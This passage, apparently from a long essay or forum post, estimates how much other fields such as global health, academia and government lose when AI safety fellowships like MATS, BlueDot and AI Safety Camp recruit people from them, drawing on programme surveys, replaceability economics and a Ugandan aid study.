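BlueDot Impact has some of the best evidence, because it asked about people's plans before they took its course. Its *2022 AI Alignment Course Impact* covers the 342 of 450 applicants who were offered places that year. Their applications included a CV or online profile, their experience in AI safety and their career plans. BlueDot judged that only 18 of the 342 were working on AI safety at the time. It surveyed alumni in January 2024, searched online for their work, and found that 123 were now working roughly full-time on AI safety, an increase of 105.

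Of those 105, 85 had already written in their applications that they wanted to work in AI safety. They had tentative plans for getting in, and BlueDot believes that it helped them do so sooner and do better work. The other 20 had expressed no interest in such a career. BlueDot thinks most of these 20 would not be in the field without the course. (Its conclusion drops the "most" and counts all 20.)

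So about four in five of the new entrants already wanted to make the move. Their old fields would probably have lost many of them anyway, only later. Suppose that the course brought each of the 85 into AI safety a year early and the 20 for a whole career of 20 years:

85 × 1 + 20 × 20 = 485 years of other work given up

The 20 people account for 400 of those years, or 82%. To estimate W for the whole course, BlueDot would need to know much more about the 20 than about the 85. It says each of the 20 either had a different career in mind or had done no career planning, but doesn't say how many were in each group or what the other careers were. The application forms should contain both facts.

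Some of the 85 might have tried to enter the field without BlueDot's help and failed. If 20 of them would have failed, the course diverted those 20 for their whole careers too, and the total rises to 865 years. BlueDot's survey can't rule this out, because all the respondents had taken the course.

Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, an outside assessment by Sam Holton and Misha Yagudin, got very different answers from different methods. Holton and Yagudin looked up 101 people from three online camps. Of these, 21 had published nothing on AI or AI safety before the camp but did so afterwards, not counting their camp project and anything that followed from it. Excluding those who already had research experience in AI or a related field left eight who had plausibly changed direction. Of 24 participants who answered a survey, four said the camp had been pivotal in getting them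 to start alignment research, and eight called it a nudge in a direction they were already going.

| Who counts as brought in by the programme | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| BlueDot: everyone who newly entered AI safety | 105 of 342 | 31% |
| BlueDot: those with no earlier interest | 20 of 342 | 6% |
| AI Safety Camp: first publication after the camp | 21 of 101 | 21% |
| AI Safety Camp: the same, without earlier research experience | 8 of 101 | 8% |
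| AI Safety Camp: survey respondents who called it pivotal | 4 of 24 | 17% |
| AI Safety Camp: the same, counting everyone who didn't reply as a no | 4 of 249 | 1.6% |

Arb Research considered the 8% figure the most reliable and based its estimate of 5–10% on it, with 70% confidence. Two of its directors are alumni of AI Safety Camp, but Holton investigated independently and had expected to find almost nobody whose path had really changed. A commenter on *Funding case AI Safety Camp* who works at Apollo Research is one of the clear cases of such a change. The camp got this person into the field, and they know of no other formal programme, then or since, that could have done the same.

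The two stricter counts, 6% and 8%, are encouragingly close, though they define a change of direction differently and the agreement may be luck. If they are about right, most participants either would have gone into AI safety anyway or go back to what they were doing, and in both cases the programme takes little from other fields. Most of the loss to those fields comes from the few participants who move into AI safety because of the programme.

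### What MATS asked its alumni

MATS selects people who are further along. A commenter from MATS describes its main goal as getting talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, rather than finding people who would never have entered otherwise. If that is right, W should be small for most fellows, because they would soon have left their old work anyway.

The published surveys partly support this. In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of those, 49% were working or interning in AI safety and 29% were researching it independently. Asked whether their publications would have existed without the programme, 78% answered that they "possibly" or "probably" would not. That share falls to 36% of all alumni surveyed if none of those who didn't reply would have said the same. Saying that a publication might not have existed is also a much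 weaker claim than saying that the person would have been working elsewhere.

Alumni also told MATS whether they would have come for less money. The stipend in summer 2023 was $4,800 a month, and 30% said they would have taken part for nothing. People that keen would probably have found another way into the field. Their willingness to work unpaid is better evidence of motivation than of a low W, because a well-paid engineer with savings can afford an unpaid summer more easily than a nurse can.

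MATS asked its alumni whether the programme had made any of their outcomes worse than they would otherwise have been, and many said no. A former machine learning engineer thought they would have improved more as an engineer by staying in their job, where the technical problems were harder. A doctoral student said that leaving for a while to do something unrelated had slightly damaged their relationship with their supervisor. Another respondent would probably not have gone into technical research without MATS, and was less than 70% sure that the change was for the better.

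These are costs to the alumni themselves, and most concern skills in AI. The question didn't cover the former employer or the people who had benefited from the old work, so someone who had left a hospital could truthfully have answered that their career had only improved.

A later survey, from 2025, had 123 respondents. The results MATS has published cover where alumni work and how the programme helped them, but not what they would have done otherwise. Better skills were credited by 32 respondents, a stronger CV by 30 and professional contacts by 24. According to the analysis, the survey attracted engaged and successful alumni, so its results are best read as an upper limit.

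ARENA uses "counterfactual" in an even narrower sense, asking participants how long they would have needed to learn the same material without supervision. In May and June the average answer was 9.6 weeks. The question assumes that they would have learned it anyway, but one participant wrote that the main benefit was the structure and motivation "for it to actually happen", which suggests that this person may otherwise not have studied AI safety at all.

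### When the move doesn't work out

The evidence so far is mostly about people who got in. For those who don't, the loss depends on whether they left their job first. The programmes have much better figures on how many people they reject than on what those people do next.

Many applicants are rejected. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* shows applications rising from 878 to 2,210 over three rounds. For summer 2026, MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* counts 2,203 people after removing duplicates, of whom 126 (5.7%) received offers. ARENA had about 370 applications for its January course and 571 for its May course, each with around 30 places. BlueDot's 2022 course accepted three-quarters of applicants, but it was online and people could take it alongside a job.

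Most rejected applicants have probably lost only the time they spent applying. MATS's summer programme lasts 12 weeks, so few people would resign from a job before hearing whether they had a place. If each of the 2,077 people without an offer had spent five hours on the application, an invented but modest figure, they would have spent about 10,000 hours in total, or five working years. The 126 people with offers would spend about 30 working years in total on the programme. Applying does take time from rejected applicants' other work, but that loss is small compared with what the fellows' previous fields lose if even a few successful fellows never return.

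MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 people in the 2026 round, a quarter of the applicants, had applied before. Some may have kept a good job throughout, and others may have spent the year on unpaid projects to improve their chances. The second group's old fields lose far more, but the application form's yes-or-no question about earlier attempts doesn't distinguish between the two groups.

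Getting into a programme doesn't end the job search. On the last day of ARENA's January course, four participants were in hiring processes and 24 were applying for full-time safety jobs or planning to. In June, six of the 26 had full-time posts due to start within four months, but all six had received their offers before the course began. A survey on the last day is too early to show how many searches fail, but it does show that these programmes often train people before there is a post for them, which is risky for anyone who has already resigned.

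Outcomes are better among MATS's older alumni. According to MATS, 80% of those who graduated before 2025 now work directly in AI safety or security. The rest haven't necessarily failed, and some have gone back to what they did before. One respondent to the 2024 survey was a postdoctoral researcher on other topics who still thought about AI safety in their spare time, and whose field had lost a few months of their work. Another had been applying for years to any safety job that fitted their constraints, found short-term grants too stressful, and was "starting to doubt that my counterfactual impact would be good".

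People can also count as successes for a long time without having a secure job. A commenter on Arb Research's assessment had just left a job when they joined AI Safety Camp. They spent four months studying and working on their project, went on to MATS, and then did about a year of independent research, with funding for another eight and a half months. Their old employer had already lost them, and if the grants stopped, AI safety would lose them too. They would then have to look for work after at least two years away from their previous career.

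### What a better study would ask

The simplest improvement would be to ask on the application form, "If neither this programme nor any other in AI safety takes you, what do you expect to be doing in eighteen months?" Applicants could give rough probabilities for two or three options, and say whether they would leave their current job before finding another. It is important to ask before anyone knows the result, because afterwards applicants have a reason to remember their old prospects as dull if they were accepted, or as attractive if they were rejected.

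Applicants' predictions of what they would do if rejected may be wrong, but the study can check them against what rejected applicants actually did. If 40% of the rejected applicants expected to stay in academic research and only 20% are still there eighteen months later, the study can use that gap to correct the predictions of those who were accepted.

The next step is to compare applicants just above the admission line with those just below it, as Thomas-Walters recommends. MATS already has suitable groups. For summer 2026, its mentors ranked 189 people highly enough to consider taking them, offered places to 126 and put the other 63 on a waiting list. The two groups aren't identical, because mentors preferred the first, but selection is not very precise. When MATS (2026) compared applications with mentors' later ratings of the people admitted, the information in the applications explained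 between 8% and 34% of the variation in the ratings, depending on the round. Luck must therefore have decided many of the places near the line.

Here is an invented result for 100 people on each side:

| Main work eighteen months later | Just admitted | Just rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 70 | 50 | +20 |
| Commercial software | 20 | 30 | −10 |
| Academic research | 8 | 15 | −7 |
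| Health | 2 | 5 | −3 |

The programme added 20 people to AI safety, and the last column shows where they came from without relying on answers to a hypothetical question. If a year of work is worth 0.2 units in commercial software, 1 in academic research and 3 in health, the other fields lose 2 + 7 + 9 = 18 units a year before anyone replaces the people who left. Health accounts for half of that loss, although only three people left it.

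One difficulty for a real study is that applicants just below the cutoff may get into another programme, as some of MATS's returning applicants presumably have. The comparison would then measure what one programme adds when the others exist. That programme's funder needs to know this, but it doesn't help in judging field-building as a whole, so the question on the form should refer to AI safety programmes in general.

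The comparison also leaves out the strongest applicants, who are well above the cutoff. A commenter who works on ML4Good's training programmes said the programmes exist mostly for the best three people in a group. Thomas-Walters replied to a similar objection that the best applicants are also the most likely to have entered AI safety without help. Both may be right, but exceptional people probably have exceptional alternatives too, so a study of borderline applicants could easily underestimate W for the strongest ones.

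Choosing at random among good applicants would give clearer evidence, and a global health worker suggested that MATS try it for one round. The commenter from MATS objected that mentors are volunteers who insist on choosing their own fellows, and that the most important outcomes take 6 to 18 months to appear. Following up applicants whom mentors have already turned down would still let mentors choose, but it would require the applicants' consent or another legal basis for using their data, and perhaps a small payment for answering a survey.

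The small sample size is harder to fix. With 126 people in one group and 63 in the other, MATS could measure the difference in the share working in AI safety only to within about 15 percentage points either way. Pooling three rounds of that size would narrow this to about 9 points. That may be enough to show whether the programme moves people into the field, but not which fields they leave. In the invented table, the loss of three health workers is uncertain by about five either way, so the true figure could be anywhere from none to eight, and the total loss anywhere from 9 to 33 units. Reducing the uncertainty about health workers to one or two people would take more than 1,000 applicants in each group.

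Few people in any one round are leaving unusually valuable work, so a programme can interview them all and telephone the places they left. A statistical comparison is the wrong method for this group.

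## Whether the posts they leave are filled again

Some people think W hardly matters because when a recruit leaves a post, somebody else takes it. If a health department replaces a departing epidemiologist with someone just as good, W' equals W and public health loses nothing, however valuable the work is. This is a claim about hiring, so someone can hold it without ranking AI safety above public health. Evidence could settle it, but nobody seems to have published any about the employers that AI safety recruits leave.

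### The surgeon argument and its correction

80,000 Hours popularised this kind of reasoning in its early years. A surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations has a smaller impact than 100 lives saved, because another surgeon would probably have taken the job otherwise and saved many of the same patients. 80,000 Hours applied the argument to jobs people were thinking of taking, but it works equally well for jobs they leave. If a surgeon resigns to work on AI safety, a replacement will probably save many of the patients that surgeon would have saved.

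In 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), co-founder Benjamin Todd warned readers against relying on the replaceability argument. He wrote that it shows a person's true impact is less than it appears, but not how much less, and that half of a large impact is still large. Todd gave three reasons why the reduction might be small: the employer may find nobody else at the same salary, the best candidate may be much better than the next one, and the person who would otherwise have had the job is free to do something useful elsewhere.

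Todd also apologised because 80,000 Hours had sometimes suggested that a person's direct impact in a job was typically near zero. He feared that this had put people off working for high-impact organisations, including 80,000 Hours itself.

The same reasons apply to the post a recruit leaves, and make the loss there larger. The health department loses all of W if it can't find a successor, and most of W if the successor is much weaker. A successor who comes from another useful job leaves a gap there, which starts a displacement chain. Anyone who uses Todd's reasons to argue that safety posts are hard to fill should also check whether the old post is hard to fill.

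Let r be the share of the recruit's results that the next candidate would have achieved in the safety post, and q the share that a successor achieves in the old post. The basic calculation becomes:

net gain = (1 − r) × S − (1 − q) × W

| Next candidate for the safety post (r) | Successor in the old post (q) | Net gain | The move does good if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.5S − 0.5W | S is more than W |
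| 90% | 90% | 0.1S − 0.1W | S is more than W |
| 50% | 90% | 0.5S − 0.1W | S is more than a fifth of W |
| 90% | 50% | 0.1S − 0.5W | S is more than five times W |

Replacements can change whether a move is worthwhile only when one post is easier to fill than the other. If both are equally easy to fill, replacements only make the gain or loss from the move smaller. The last row might describe a specialist who leaves a small laboratory for a safety job with hundreds of strong applicants.

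An experienced person's old post is harder to fill than it looks. A department that loses someone after ten years has to replace a person who knows the job, whereas the safety employer is choosing among people who are all new to its work. A student who would have gone to medical school is much easier to replace, because the next applicant takes the place and will probably make almost as good a doctor.

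Todd suggested that people ask a prospective employer what it would do if it couldn't hire them. Recruits could also ask the employer they are leaving what it will do without them, since it will know far more about that than a fellowship's staff would.

### How much of a job disappears

Economists approach the same problem through supply and demand. When someone leaves a field, workers there become slightly scarcer and pay rises a little. Higher pay attracts some newcomers, but it also persuades some employers to manage with fewer people. In the simplest model, the field ends up short by this fraction of a worker:

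e_d / (e_s + e_d)

Here e_s, the elasticity of supply, measures how strongly workers respond to a change in pay, and e_d, the elasticity of demand, measures how strongly employers respond. If the two are equal, the field loses half a worker. If workers respond four times as strongly as employers, it loses a fifth of a worker. If employers keep a fixed number of posts whatever they cost, e_d is close to zero and the field loses almost nobody.

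*Replaceability arguments are overblown*, an essay that criticises the surgeon style of argument, uses the same model. In a comment on the essay, Todd said that an extra person looking for work in an ordinary job market adds between 0.2 and 0.8 of a job. By the same logic, a departure removes between 0.2 and 0.8 of a job. Todd offered no data for this range, and it is too wide to show whether the old field recovers most of its loss or very little. *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* (2014), which 80,000 Hours published, concludes that the effect varies greatly between industries and depends partly on regulation.

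The essay's main objection concerns what it calls threshold hiring. Some firms, such as Jane Street in the essay's example, have no fixed number of posts and hire everyone who is good enough. If Jane Street does hire this way, it may not have hired anyone in place of Neel Nanda, who nearly took a job there. A research institute that hires every outstanding applicant would likewise have one fewer scientist when somebody leaves.

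Another commenter, Paul, doubted that hiring thresholds stay fixed. If people leave a sector, its employers would probably lower their standards gradually until they have nearly as many staff as before. The loss would then be in the quality of the staff rather than their number, so a university department could fill every post and still be worse than it was.

### When an aid organisation hired the village health worker

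The most informative measurements come from rural Uganda. In about 2009 the government began recruiting volunteers to visit households with small children or pregnant women and give them health advice and free basic medicines. It wanted two volunteers in each village, but in the areas that economists later studied, it found and kept one in only about half the villages. A large international aid organisation then started a very similar programme, whose workers earned money.

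*The Unintended Consequences of NGO-Provided Aid on Government Services in Uganda* (Deserranno, Nansamba and Qian, 2020) compares 127 villages. In June 2010 the NGO entered 66 of them, 36 of which already had a government health worker. Interviewers surveyed households just before the NGO arrived and again in December 2012. Because the 66 villages were chosen at random, differences between them and the rest are good evidence of the NGO's effect.

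The organisation recruited about one person in every village it entered. In villages with a government worker, 39% of its recruits had held that post. The government hardly ever filled the post again. District officials told the researchers that local health facilities were supposed to find successors, but most were too short of staff to do so or even to keep track of who had left.

The results depended heavily on whom the organisation hired:

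| Villages the organisation entered | Households getting care from any health worker | Infant deaths per 1,000 births |
|---|---|---|
| No government worker before | Up 33 percentage points | Down 84 |
| Government worker stayed; organisation hired someone else | Up 7 points (could be chance) | Down 39 |
| Organisation hired the government worker | Down 24 points | Up 64 |

An extra 64 deaths per 1,000 births is a very large effect, and it left infant mortality about as high as in villages with no health worker at all. The volunteers and the organisation's workers were the only source of modern medicine in these very poor villages, so a few missed visits can matter a great deal.

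The last two rows call for some caution because the organisation entered villages at random but didn't choose its workers at random. It hired the government's volunteer more often in small villages, which may have had fewer capable people and other disadvantages. The researchers adjusted for village size, earlier infant deaths, distance to clinics and much else, but still call this comparison descriptive.

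The average over all the villages with a government worker is more reliable. In those villages, the share of households receiving care fell by 14 percentage points from about 59%, a relative fall of 23%. *Aid Crowd-Out* (Deserranno, Nansamba and Qian, 2020), the first version of the study, put the fall at about 17%. *The Charity Trap* (Nash, 2025), a forum essay that brought the study to many readers in effective altruism, gives the 39% and the 23% side by side. The 23% also covers villages where the worker stayed, so it doesn't measure the effect of losing the worker.

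A commenter on Nash's essay, Lee Crawfurd, objected that the harm appears only in some villages and that the average effect is about zero. The revised figures roughly bear this out for deaths in villages that had a government worker:

0.39 × 64 − 0.61 × 39 = about 1 extra death per 1,000 births

This rough sum ignores differences in village size, but it shows how a programme can look harmless on average while doing serious damage wherever it hires the wrong person. The organisation could have done far more good by hiring a second person in every village, if it could have found one.

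It couldn't always find one. Only 24% of the organisation's workers had finished secondary school, and they were presumably among the best-educated people in their villages. In the published version of the study, *The Impact of NGO-Provided Aid on Government Capacity* (2025), Deserranno, Nansamba and Qian concluded that the organisation often took the government's worker where skilled people were scarce, and hired a second person where they were more plentiful.

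The organisation also harmed schooling, though it did not work in education. In villages without a government health worker, its arrival lowered the chance that the local school had opened at all in the past week by about 5 percentage points, from 89%. Deserranno and colleagues suspect that the organisation had hired teachers part-time, though they had no data on the teachers themselves. Looking only at the field that seems closest to a recruit's new job could miss losses like this.

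### The objection about commission

Another commenter on Nash's essay, Nithya, pointed out that the aid organisation didn't pay these workers with aid money. They earned commission on household goods, such as soap and fortified oil, that they sold during their visits, and nothing for the health care. Perhaps care got worse because of this arrangement rather than the government's loss of volunteers.

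This is probably right about much of the harm. The person who changed employer was still living in the same village and visiting some of the same households, so the villagers hadn't lost a health worker in the ordinary sense. What changed was how that worker spent their time. Government volunteers in a similar setting gave about ten hours a week to health work. The organisation's workers put in about thirteen hours a week, but a survey of 660 of them suggests that only 21–37% of it went on free health services:

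13 × 0.21 = 2.7 hours

13 × 0.37 = 4.8 hours

Deserranno and colleagues give much the same explanation. They add that volunteers who applied to the organisation were more likely than others to say that earning money was the most important feature of a new job. People who care more about money would be quicker to neglect unpaid visits. But that can't fully explain the decline, because the same people had been doing the job before.

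The commission therefore limits what we can learn about AI safety from the deaths. But it doesn't explain why the government's post stayed empty, because the health facilities would have been just as short of staff if the aid organisation had paid a good salary for health care alone.

The Ugandan case is milder in one respect than a move into AI safety, because volunteers who changed employer still gave three to five hours a week to health care. A nurse who becomes a safety researcher gives none, so if nobody replaces the nurse, patients lose all of that nurse's care.

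In most other respects, AI safety recruits probably leave less damage behind. A university or ministry in a rich country can advertise a post nationally, and many of the applicants will be qualified. It usually also has a personnel office that notices when someone has gone. Few recruits are the only person within miles who can do their job, so the figure of 64 deaths does not apply to a fellowship in London. The study is most useful for thinking about people who leave places where qualified staff are very scarce. It is also a reminder to ask who was responsible for finding a successor and whether they did so.

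Money also drew the Ugandan volunteers away, but some people enter AI safety for less than they could earn elsewhere. Their old employers may not be able to keep them with a pay rise, but could still offer better pay to attract a successor.

### What charities know about the people they hire

Charity evaluators have long worried about this problem but have measured it little. In 2010, GiveWell's *A good response re* discussed what it called the diversion of skilled labour, the possibility that charities outbid local employers for the best people. GiveWell said it hadn't asked charities about this because it thought they were unlikely to know, but John de Wit of the Small Enterprise Foundation, a microfinance lender, then sent it an answer.

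De Wit could think of only two people, past or present, who had come from other development organisations. Both had worked on water supply, and neither had moved for better pay. Recruits to professional posts came from employers such as a producer of canned goods, a commercial farm and a law firm. The lender aimed to pay at the 25th percentile, so about three-quarters of comparable employers paid more. GiveWell summarised how its main staff had arrived:

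| Situation before joining, or first job at the lender | Share of main staff |
|---|---|
| Started at the lender in a non-professional job | 64% |
| Previously employed elsewhere | 11% |
| Unclear | 8% |
| Came straight from school | 8% |
| Volunteer | 5% |
| Chronically unemployed | 4% |

Most of these people had worked their way up inside the organisation, so it had trained skilled staff as well as hired them. The table doesn't show what the 64% had been doing before their first job there, although de Wit said that the vast majority of employees had been unemployed. This is one lender's account of itself, and the lender had good reason to want to appear harmless. But getting the information took only an email, and fellowships could collect similar information through their existing application forms.

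Nash quotes a story from Nick Laing, who helps to run health centres in northern Uganda. One of Laing's best nurses left a rural health centre without warning for a better-paid job at an aid organisation, the third nurse to do so that year. Laing's team rushed to find a replacement, but the only remaining nurse was under great strain in the meantime, and the replacement wasn't as good. The post was filled, but patients lost some care during the gap and some more afterwards.

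Laing doesn't think nurses are generally scarce. In the discussion of Nash's essay, Laing argued that unemployment in poor countries is so high that thousands of capable people would take jobs at 30–50% less than aid organisations pay. But the health centre where Laing works recently had to pay a radiographer twice as much as the person in charge. So W' can differ greatly between two posts in the same building, and a single figure for "health workers" would hide this.

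Laing had never seen anyone subtract such losses in a cost-effectiveness analysis. Another commenter asked whether the losses could make some of GiveWell's grants harmful overall. Laing thought this highly unlikely, because those charities do so much good and employers eventually replace at least some of the staff. Laing doubted that the effect could reduce a charity's cost-effectiveness by more than half, but said this was intuition.

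A halving would be a very large effect, because it would mean that the work the charity's staff gave up, after allowing for the people who replaced them, was worth half of everything the charity achieved. A grant less than twice as good as the funder's minimum would then fall below that minimum. GiveWell now asks whether health programmes divert workers, so it might notice such an effect.

Laing's limit may be too low for programmes that recruit people into AI safety. A charity that distributes bed nets achieves a great deal through the nets, and staff are only one of its expenses, whereas a fellowship achieves almost everything through the people it moves. If those people were already doing valuable work, the loss of that work could easily exceed half of the gain, or even all of it.

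Some aid workers accept the damage in an emergency. A former Médecins Sans Frontières staff member argued in the same discussion that, during a war or an epidemic, a local nurse might otherwise be a refugee or have no medicines to work with. W is low then because the local health system has collapsed. People who call AI an emergency are making a different argument, because their emergency makes S high but the recruit's old clinic is still open and still needs a nurse.

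### Replacing a scientist

Research posts are harder to fill again, because the successor must be able to do that particular research. Economists have studied this mainly by asking what happens when scientists are offered more money.

Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, used American wage data and found that government research spending significantly raised scientists' and engineers' pay, especially for physicists and aeronautical engineers. Most research spending goes on salaries, so if the number of scientists can't grow quickly, a larger budget mostly raises the pay of existing ones. Estimates that ignore this may overstate the effectiveness of research policy by 30–50%. Higher wages also made research more expensive for firms that received no government money, so public research partly displaced private research.

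A field that loses people to AI safety has the same difficulty replacing them. If it spends more on recruitment while the supply of specialists stays fixed, its laboratories may only hire them from one another. AI safety funders can add to the problem by bidding up salaries, though their effect is probably small compared with that of AI companies.

More recent estimates suggest that the supply of inventors responds only weakly to the value of patents in a field. Fernández-Villaverde, Yu and Zanetti (2025), in *Defensive Hiring and Creative Destruction*, linked American inventors' patents from 1970 to 2019 with the patents' stock-market value. When the average value of patents in a field rose by 1%, the number of inventors applying for patents in that field rose by only 0.14%. The response weakened from 0.17% before 1996 to 0.07% afterwards. At the later rate, patents in a field that had lost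 1% of its inventors would have to become about 14% more valuable to attract enough replacements.

Putting these figures into the formula for lost jobs requires an assumption about employers. Suppose first that their demand has an elasticity of 1, and then that they are very reluctant to cut posts and it is only 0.1:

| Elasticity of supply | Researchers lost per departure, demand elasticity 1 | Researchers lost per departure, demand elasticity 0.1 |
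|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 0.85 | 0.37 |
| 0.14 | 0.88 | 0.42 |
| 0.07 | 0.93 | 0.59 |

In the first case, the field loses nearly a whole researcher each time someone leaves, which is worse than the top of Todd's range. In the second, it recovers roughly half. Universities may be closer to the second case if they have a fixed number of permanent posts. Treating the value of patents as pay is also questionable, and many scientists who move into AI safety have never applied for a patent.

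The field a recruit leaves can also replace them over time. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues distinguish short-run responses from long-run ones, and the number of research doctorates awarded each year in the United States has grown several times over since 1958. If a recruit would have worked for another 30 years and the old field needs six years to train an equally good successor, it loses six years of work rather than 30. Someone who expects AI to transform research within six years can't count on that recovery.

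A field can sometimes avoid the wait by attracting an established scientist from a neighbouring subject. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, measured how hard this is, using the US National Institutes of Health's calls for proposals on specific topics. A funder had to offer four times as much money, or an extra $1 million a year, to make a scientist change direction by one standard deviation, which Myers described as a small difference in practice.

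*Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that similarity to a scientist's existing work mattered far more than the size of the budget. Being in the top 1% for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. A rare-pathogen laboratory that loses its virologist may therefore have very few realistic candidates, even if thousands of biologists could in principle learn the job.

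A grant of $1 million a year pays for research as well as persuasion, so only part of it is the cost of replacing someone. The published version of Myers's study also suggests that the scientists who respond to such calls may be productive enough to more than repay the extra expense. Still, the stipends that draw some scientists into AI safety are much smaller, probably because fellowships attract people who already want to change direction, while Myers measured how scientists in general respond. The fields these people leave have to find successors among scientists in general.

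Scientists who do change direction also tend to do less influential work at first. Hill, Yin, Stein and colleagues analysed millions of papers and patents and found that the further researchers moved from their earlier topics, the fewer citations their new work received (summarised in Nature Asia, 2025). This held even during the COVID-19 pandemic, when work on the disease was in great demand and generally had more influence. A successor from a distant field will probably achieve less than the person who left, which lowers W'. The recruit has also changed fields, so S may be lower than hoped for the same reason.

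Evidence from scientists who died unexpectedly is more encouraging. *Off the beaten path* describes a study by Azoulay and colleagues (2019) in which people from outside a field became more likely to enter it and succeed after an eminent life scientist in that field died. Perhaps they had been reluctant to compete with a famous name. In such cases a departure makes room for new people, and W' could approach or even exceed W. But these were leading figures in the life sciences, where many able people are nearby, and a small specialism may have no outsiders waiting to come in.

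### Changing the work without leaving the post

Somebody else can take over a job only if it becomes vacant, and often it doesn't. A professor who gives up research on antibiotic resistance to study language models keeps the same chair, so the university has no post to advertise.

Ugandan civil servants who work on projects funded by foreign donors while keeping their government jobs are a rough parallel. Terry (2026) summarises Maria Nagawa's research on them in *Foreign Aid and the Performance of Bureaucrats*. An extra $10,000 a year in allowances made an official 28 percentage points more likely to choose a project. Officials who got the project they wanted put more effort into it and spent less time on core government work. Because these officials kept their government jobs, their ministries had no obvious reason to hire anyone to make up for the lost work.

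The Ugandan officials chose where to put their effort because of allowances, whereas a professor who turns to AI safety may be following a conviction, but the effect on the old work is similar. In the running example, the recruit did 3 units of work in the old field. If the recruit resigns, a successor does 1 unit and the field loses 2. If the recruit keeps the post and changes subject completely, there is no successor and the field loses all 3.

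A resignation could therefore be better for antibiotic research than a change of topic if the university appoints someone else in the same subject, though it might prefer another specialist in AI. If the professor changes topic but keeps supervising doctoral students on antibiotics for a few years, much of the old work would continue. An application form that covers only whether someone is leaving their job would record no loss when the professor stays, whether or not that supervision continues. It would need to cover what will happen to the laboratory and the students.

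## Whether the loss differs between global health, biosecurity, academia and government

A field can replace someone easily if it has plenty of able candidates and enough money to hire one. The fields that AI safety recruits from differ greatly in both respects, so a departure that hardly affects one of them could be a serious loss to another. Nobody seems to have measured these losses field by field, but figures on workforce, vacancies and pay suggest that the differences within each field are large too:

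| Losing field | Probably easier to replace | Probably harder to replace |
|---|---|---|
| Global health | Project managers, since the aid cuts of 2025 | Charity founders and policy specialists |
| Biosecurity | People who have just begun training | Specialists in vaccines or in one class of pathogen |
| Academic machine learning | New PhD graduates, most of whom go into industry | Professors who supervise research |
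| Government | Generalists in large departments | AI specialists in small agencies |

Separately, programmes may not count moves into and out of AI safety alike. People leave the field as well as join it, and other causes also recruit. Even if every field replaced people equally well, the total gains these programmes report could far exceed what the world gained.

### Global health

Global health has a far larger workforce than AI safety, and some people conclude that it can easily spare someone. In 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in EA allocated across issues?*, Benjamin Todd estimated that global health received 44% of effective altruism's money in 2019 but had only 6% of its most engaged people. A commenter thought this was partly because a huge workforce outside the movement was already doing the work that effective altruists wanted done. The commenter reasoned that one more person would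 therefore be very replaceable and add little, unless it was critical that they shared the movement's priorities.

That exception may matter more than it seems to. Todd's estimates imply very different amounts of money for each engaged person:

Global health: $185 million ÷ 133 people = about $1.4 million each

AI risk: $40 million ÷ 430 people = about $93,000 each

A large workforce makes it easy to replace people who carry out health programmes, such as those delivering bed nets, but not necessarily the few who choose which programmes to fund. If some of the 133 people were deciding which health programmes received the $185 million, a weaker successor could have made expensive mistakes.

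Todd advised people unsure whether to work on global health or a cause with too few resources to choose the second by default. His advice depended mainly on priorities among causes. Attendees at a 2020 meeting of effective altruism's leaders, many of them from longtermist organisations, thought global poverty should get 9% of the movement's money and labour, and Todd estimated that it was getting 30%. Someone with different priorities can agree that most health workers are replaceable and still reject the advice.

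Basnak and Snowden (2025) report in *Updates on Open Philanthropy's Effective Giving & Careers program* that their programme, which covers global health and animal welfare, had spent 71% of its money on fundraising for charities and only 13% on talent. This was mainly because money was a bigger bottleneck than talent in these causes, compared with global catastrophic risks. But they also thought that helping people into influential positions, such as policy jobs, could be especially promising. For example, a good logistics manager couldn't simply take over from a health economist who can persuade a finance ministry to raise tobacco taxes.

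Charity founders may be scarce too. Coefficient Giving's *How One Incubator Has Helped Launch 50 High-Impact Nonprofits* (2026) describes how Ambitious Impact (AIM) researches cost-effective ways to help people or animals, then recruits entrepreneurs to start charities based on that research. If a promising founder chooses AI safety instead, the charity may start a year late or never, unless AIM has someone equally good available.

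AIM seems to worry that low pay has put off good applicants. It used to give participants a flat £1,900 a month by default. According to AIM's *Public service announcement*, participants now choose an amount to suit their circumstances, and AIM expects most to choose between $2,000 and $5,000. MATS pays $15,000 for 12 weeks, about $5,400 a month, and also provides housing and meals. That difference probably won't decide many careers, but it could matter to someone with children or debts.

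### After the aid cuts

In 2025 the United States dismantled USAID, which had employed 10,550 people, about half of them from other countries (Fortune, 2025). Job losses spread well beyond the agency, and Devex (2025) reported an estimate of nearly 20,500. *Tracking the humanitarian layoff surge* (DevelopmentAid) reports that Gavi, which supplies vaccines to poor countries, cut 155 jobs, or 24% of its staff, and that Johns Hopkins University cut more than 2,000. *How aid cuts are shaking up development academia* (Donback, 2026) reports that organisations based in Geneva, including Gavi, lost about 2,500 jobs.

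Devex's *10 ways the global development job market shifted in 2025* (2025) reports that postings on its job board fell by about 25%, with the greatest decrease in global health. Advertisements for chiefs of party, who lead aid projects, fell by 94%. A health organisation that still has money can therefore choose among very experienced candidates, so a replacement's work should be worth nearly as much as that of the person who left. Someone who has already been laid off gives up only the next job they would have found, which might have been outside health.

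The most experienced people may have the worst job prospects. *Collateral Damage* (Oberlander, 2026) surveyed USAID's former Foreign Service officers from March 2026, a year after the agency sent out redundancy letters. The Foreign Service Journal (2026), which published the results, reports that 64% of those aged 26 to 35 had found full-time work, and that the chance of finding it fell sharply with age. A fellowship that took on an unemployed officer in their fifties would gain decades of experience and probably take very little from global health, at least in the short run.

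When an employer is still cutting jobs, one person's resignation can save a colleague's job. Suppose a health charity has to cut ten of its forty staff. If one of the forty resigns to work on AI safety, the charity has to dismiss only nine others, and the colleague who keeps their job in effect replaces the recruit. If the recruit did 3 units of good a year and the colleague does 2, the charity loses 1 unit a year.

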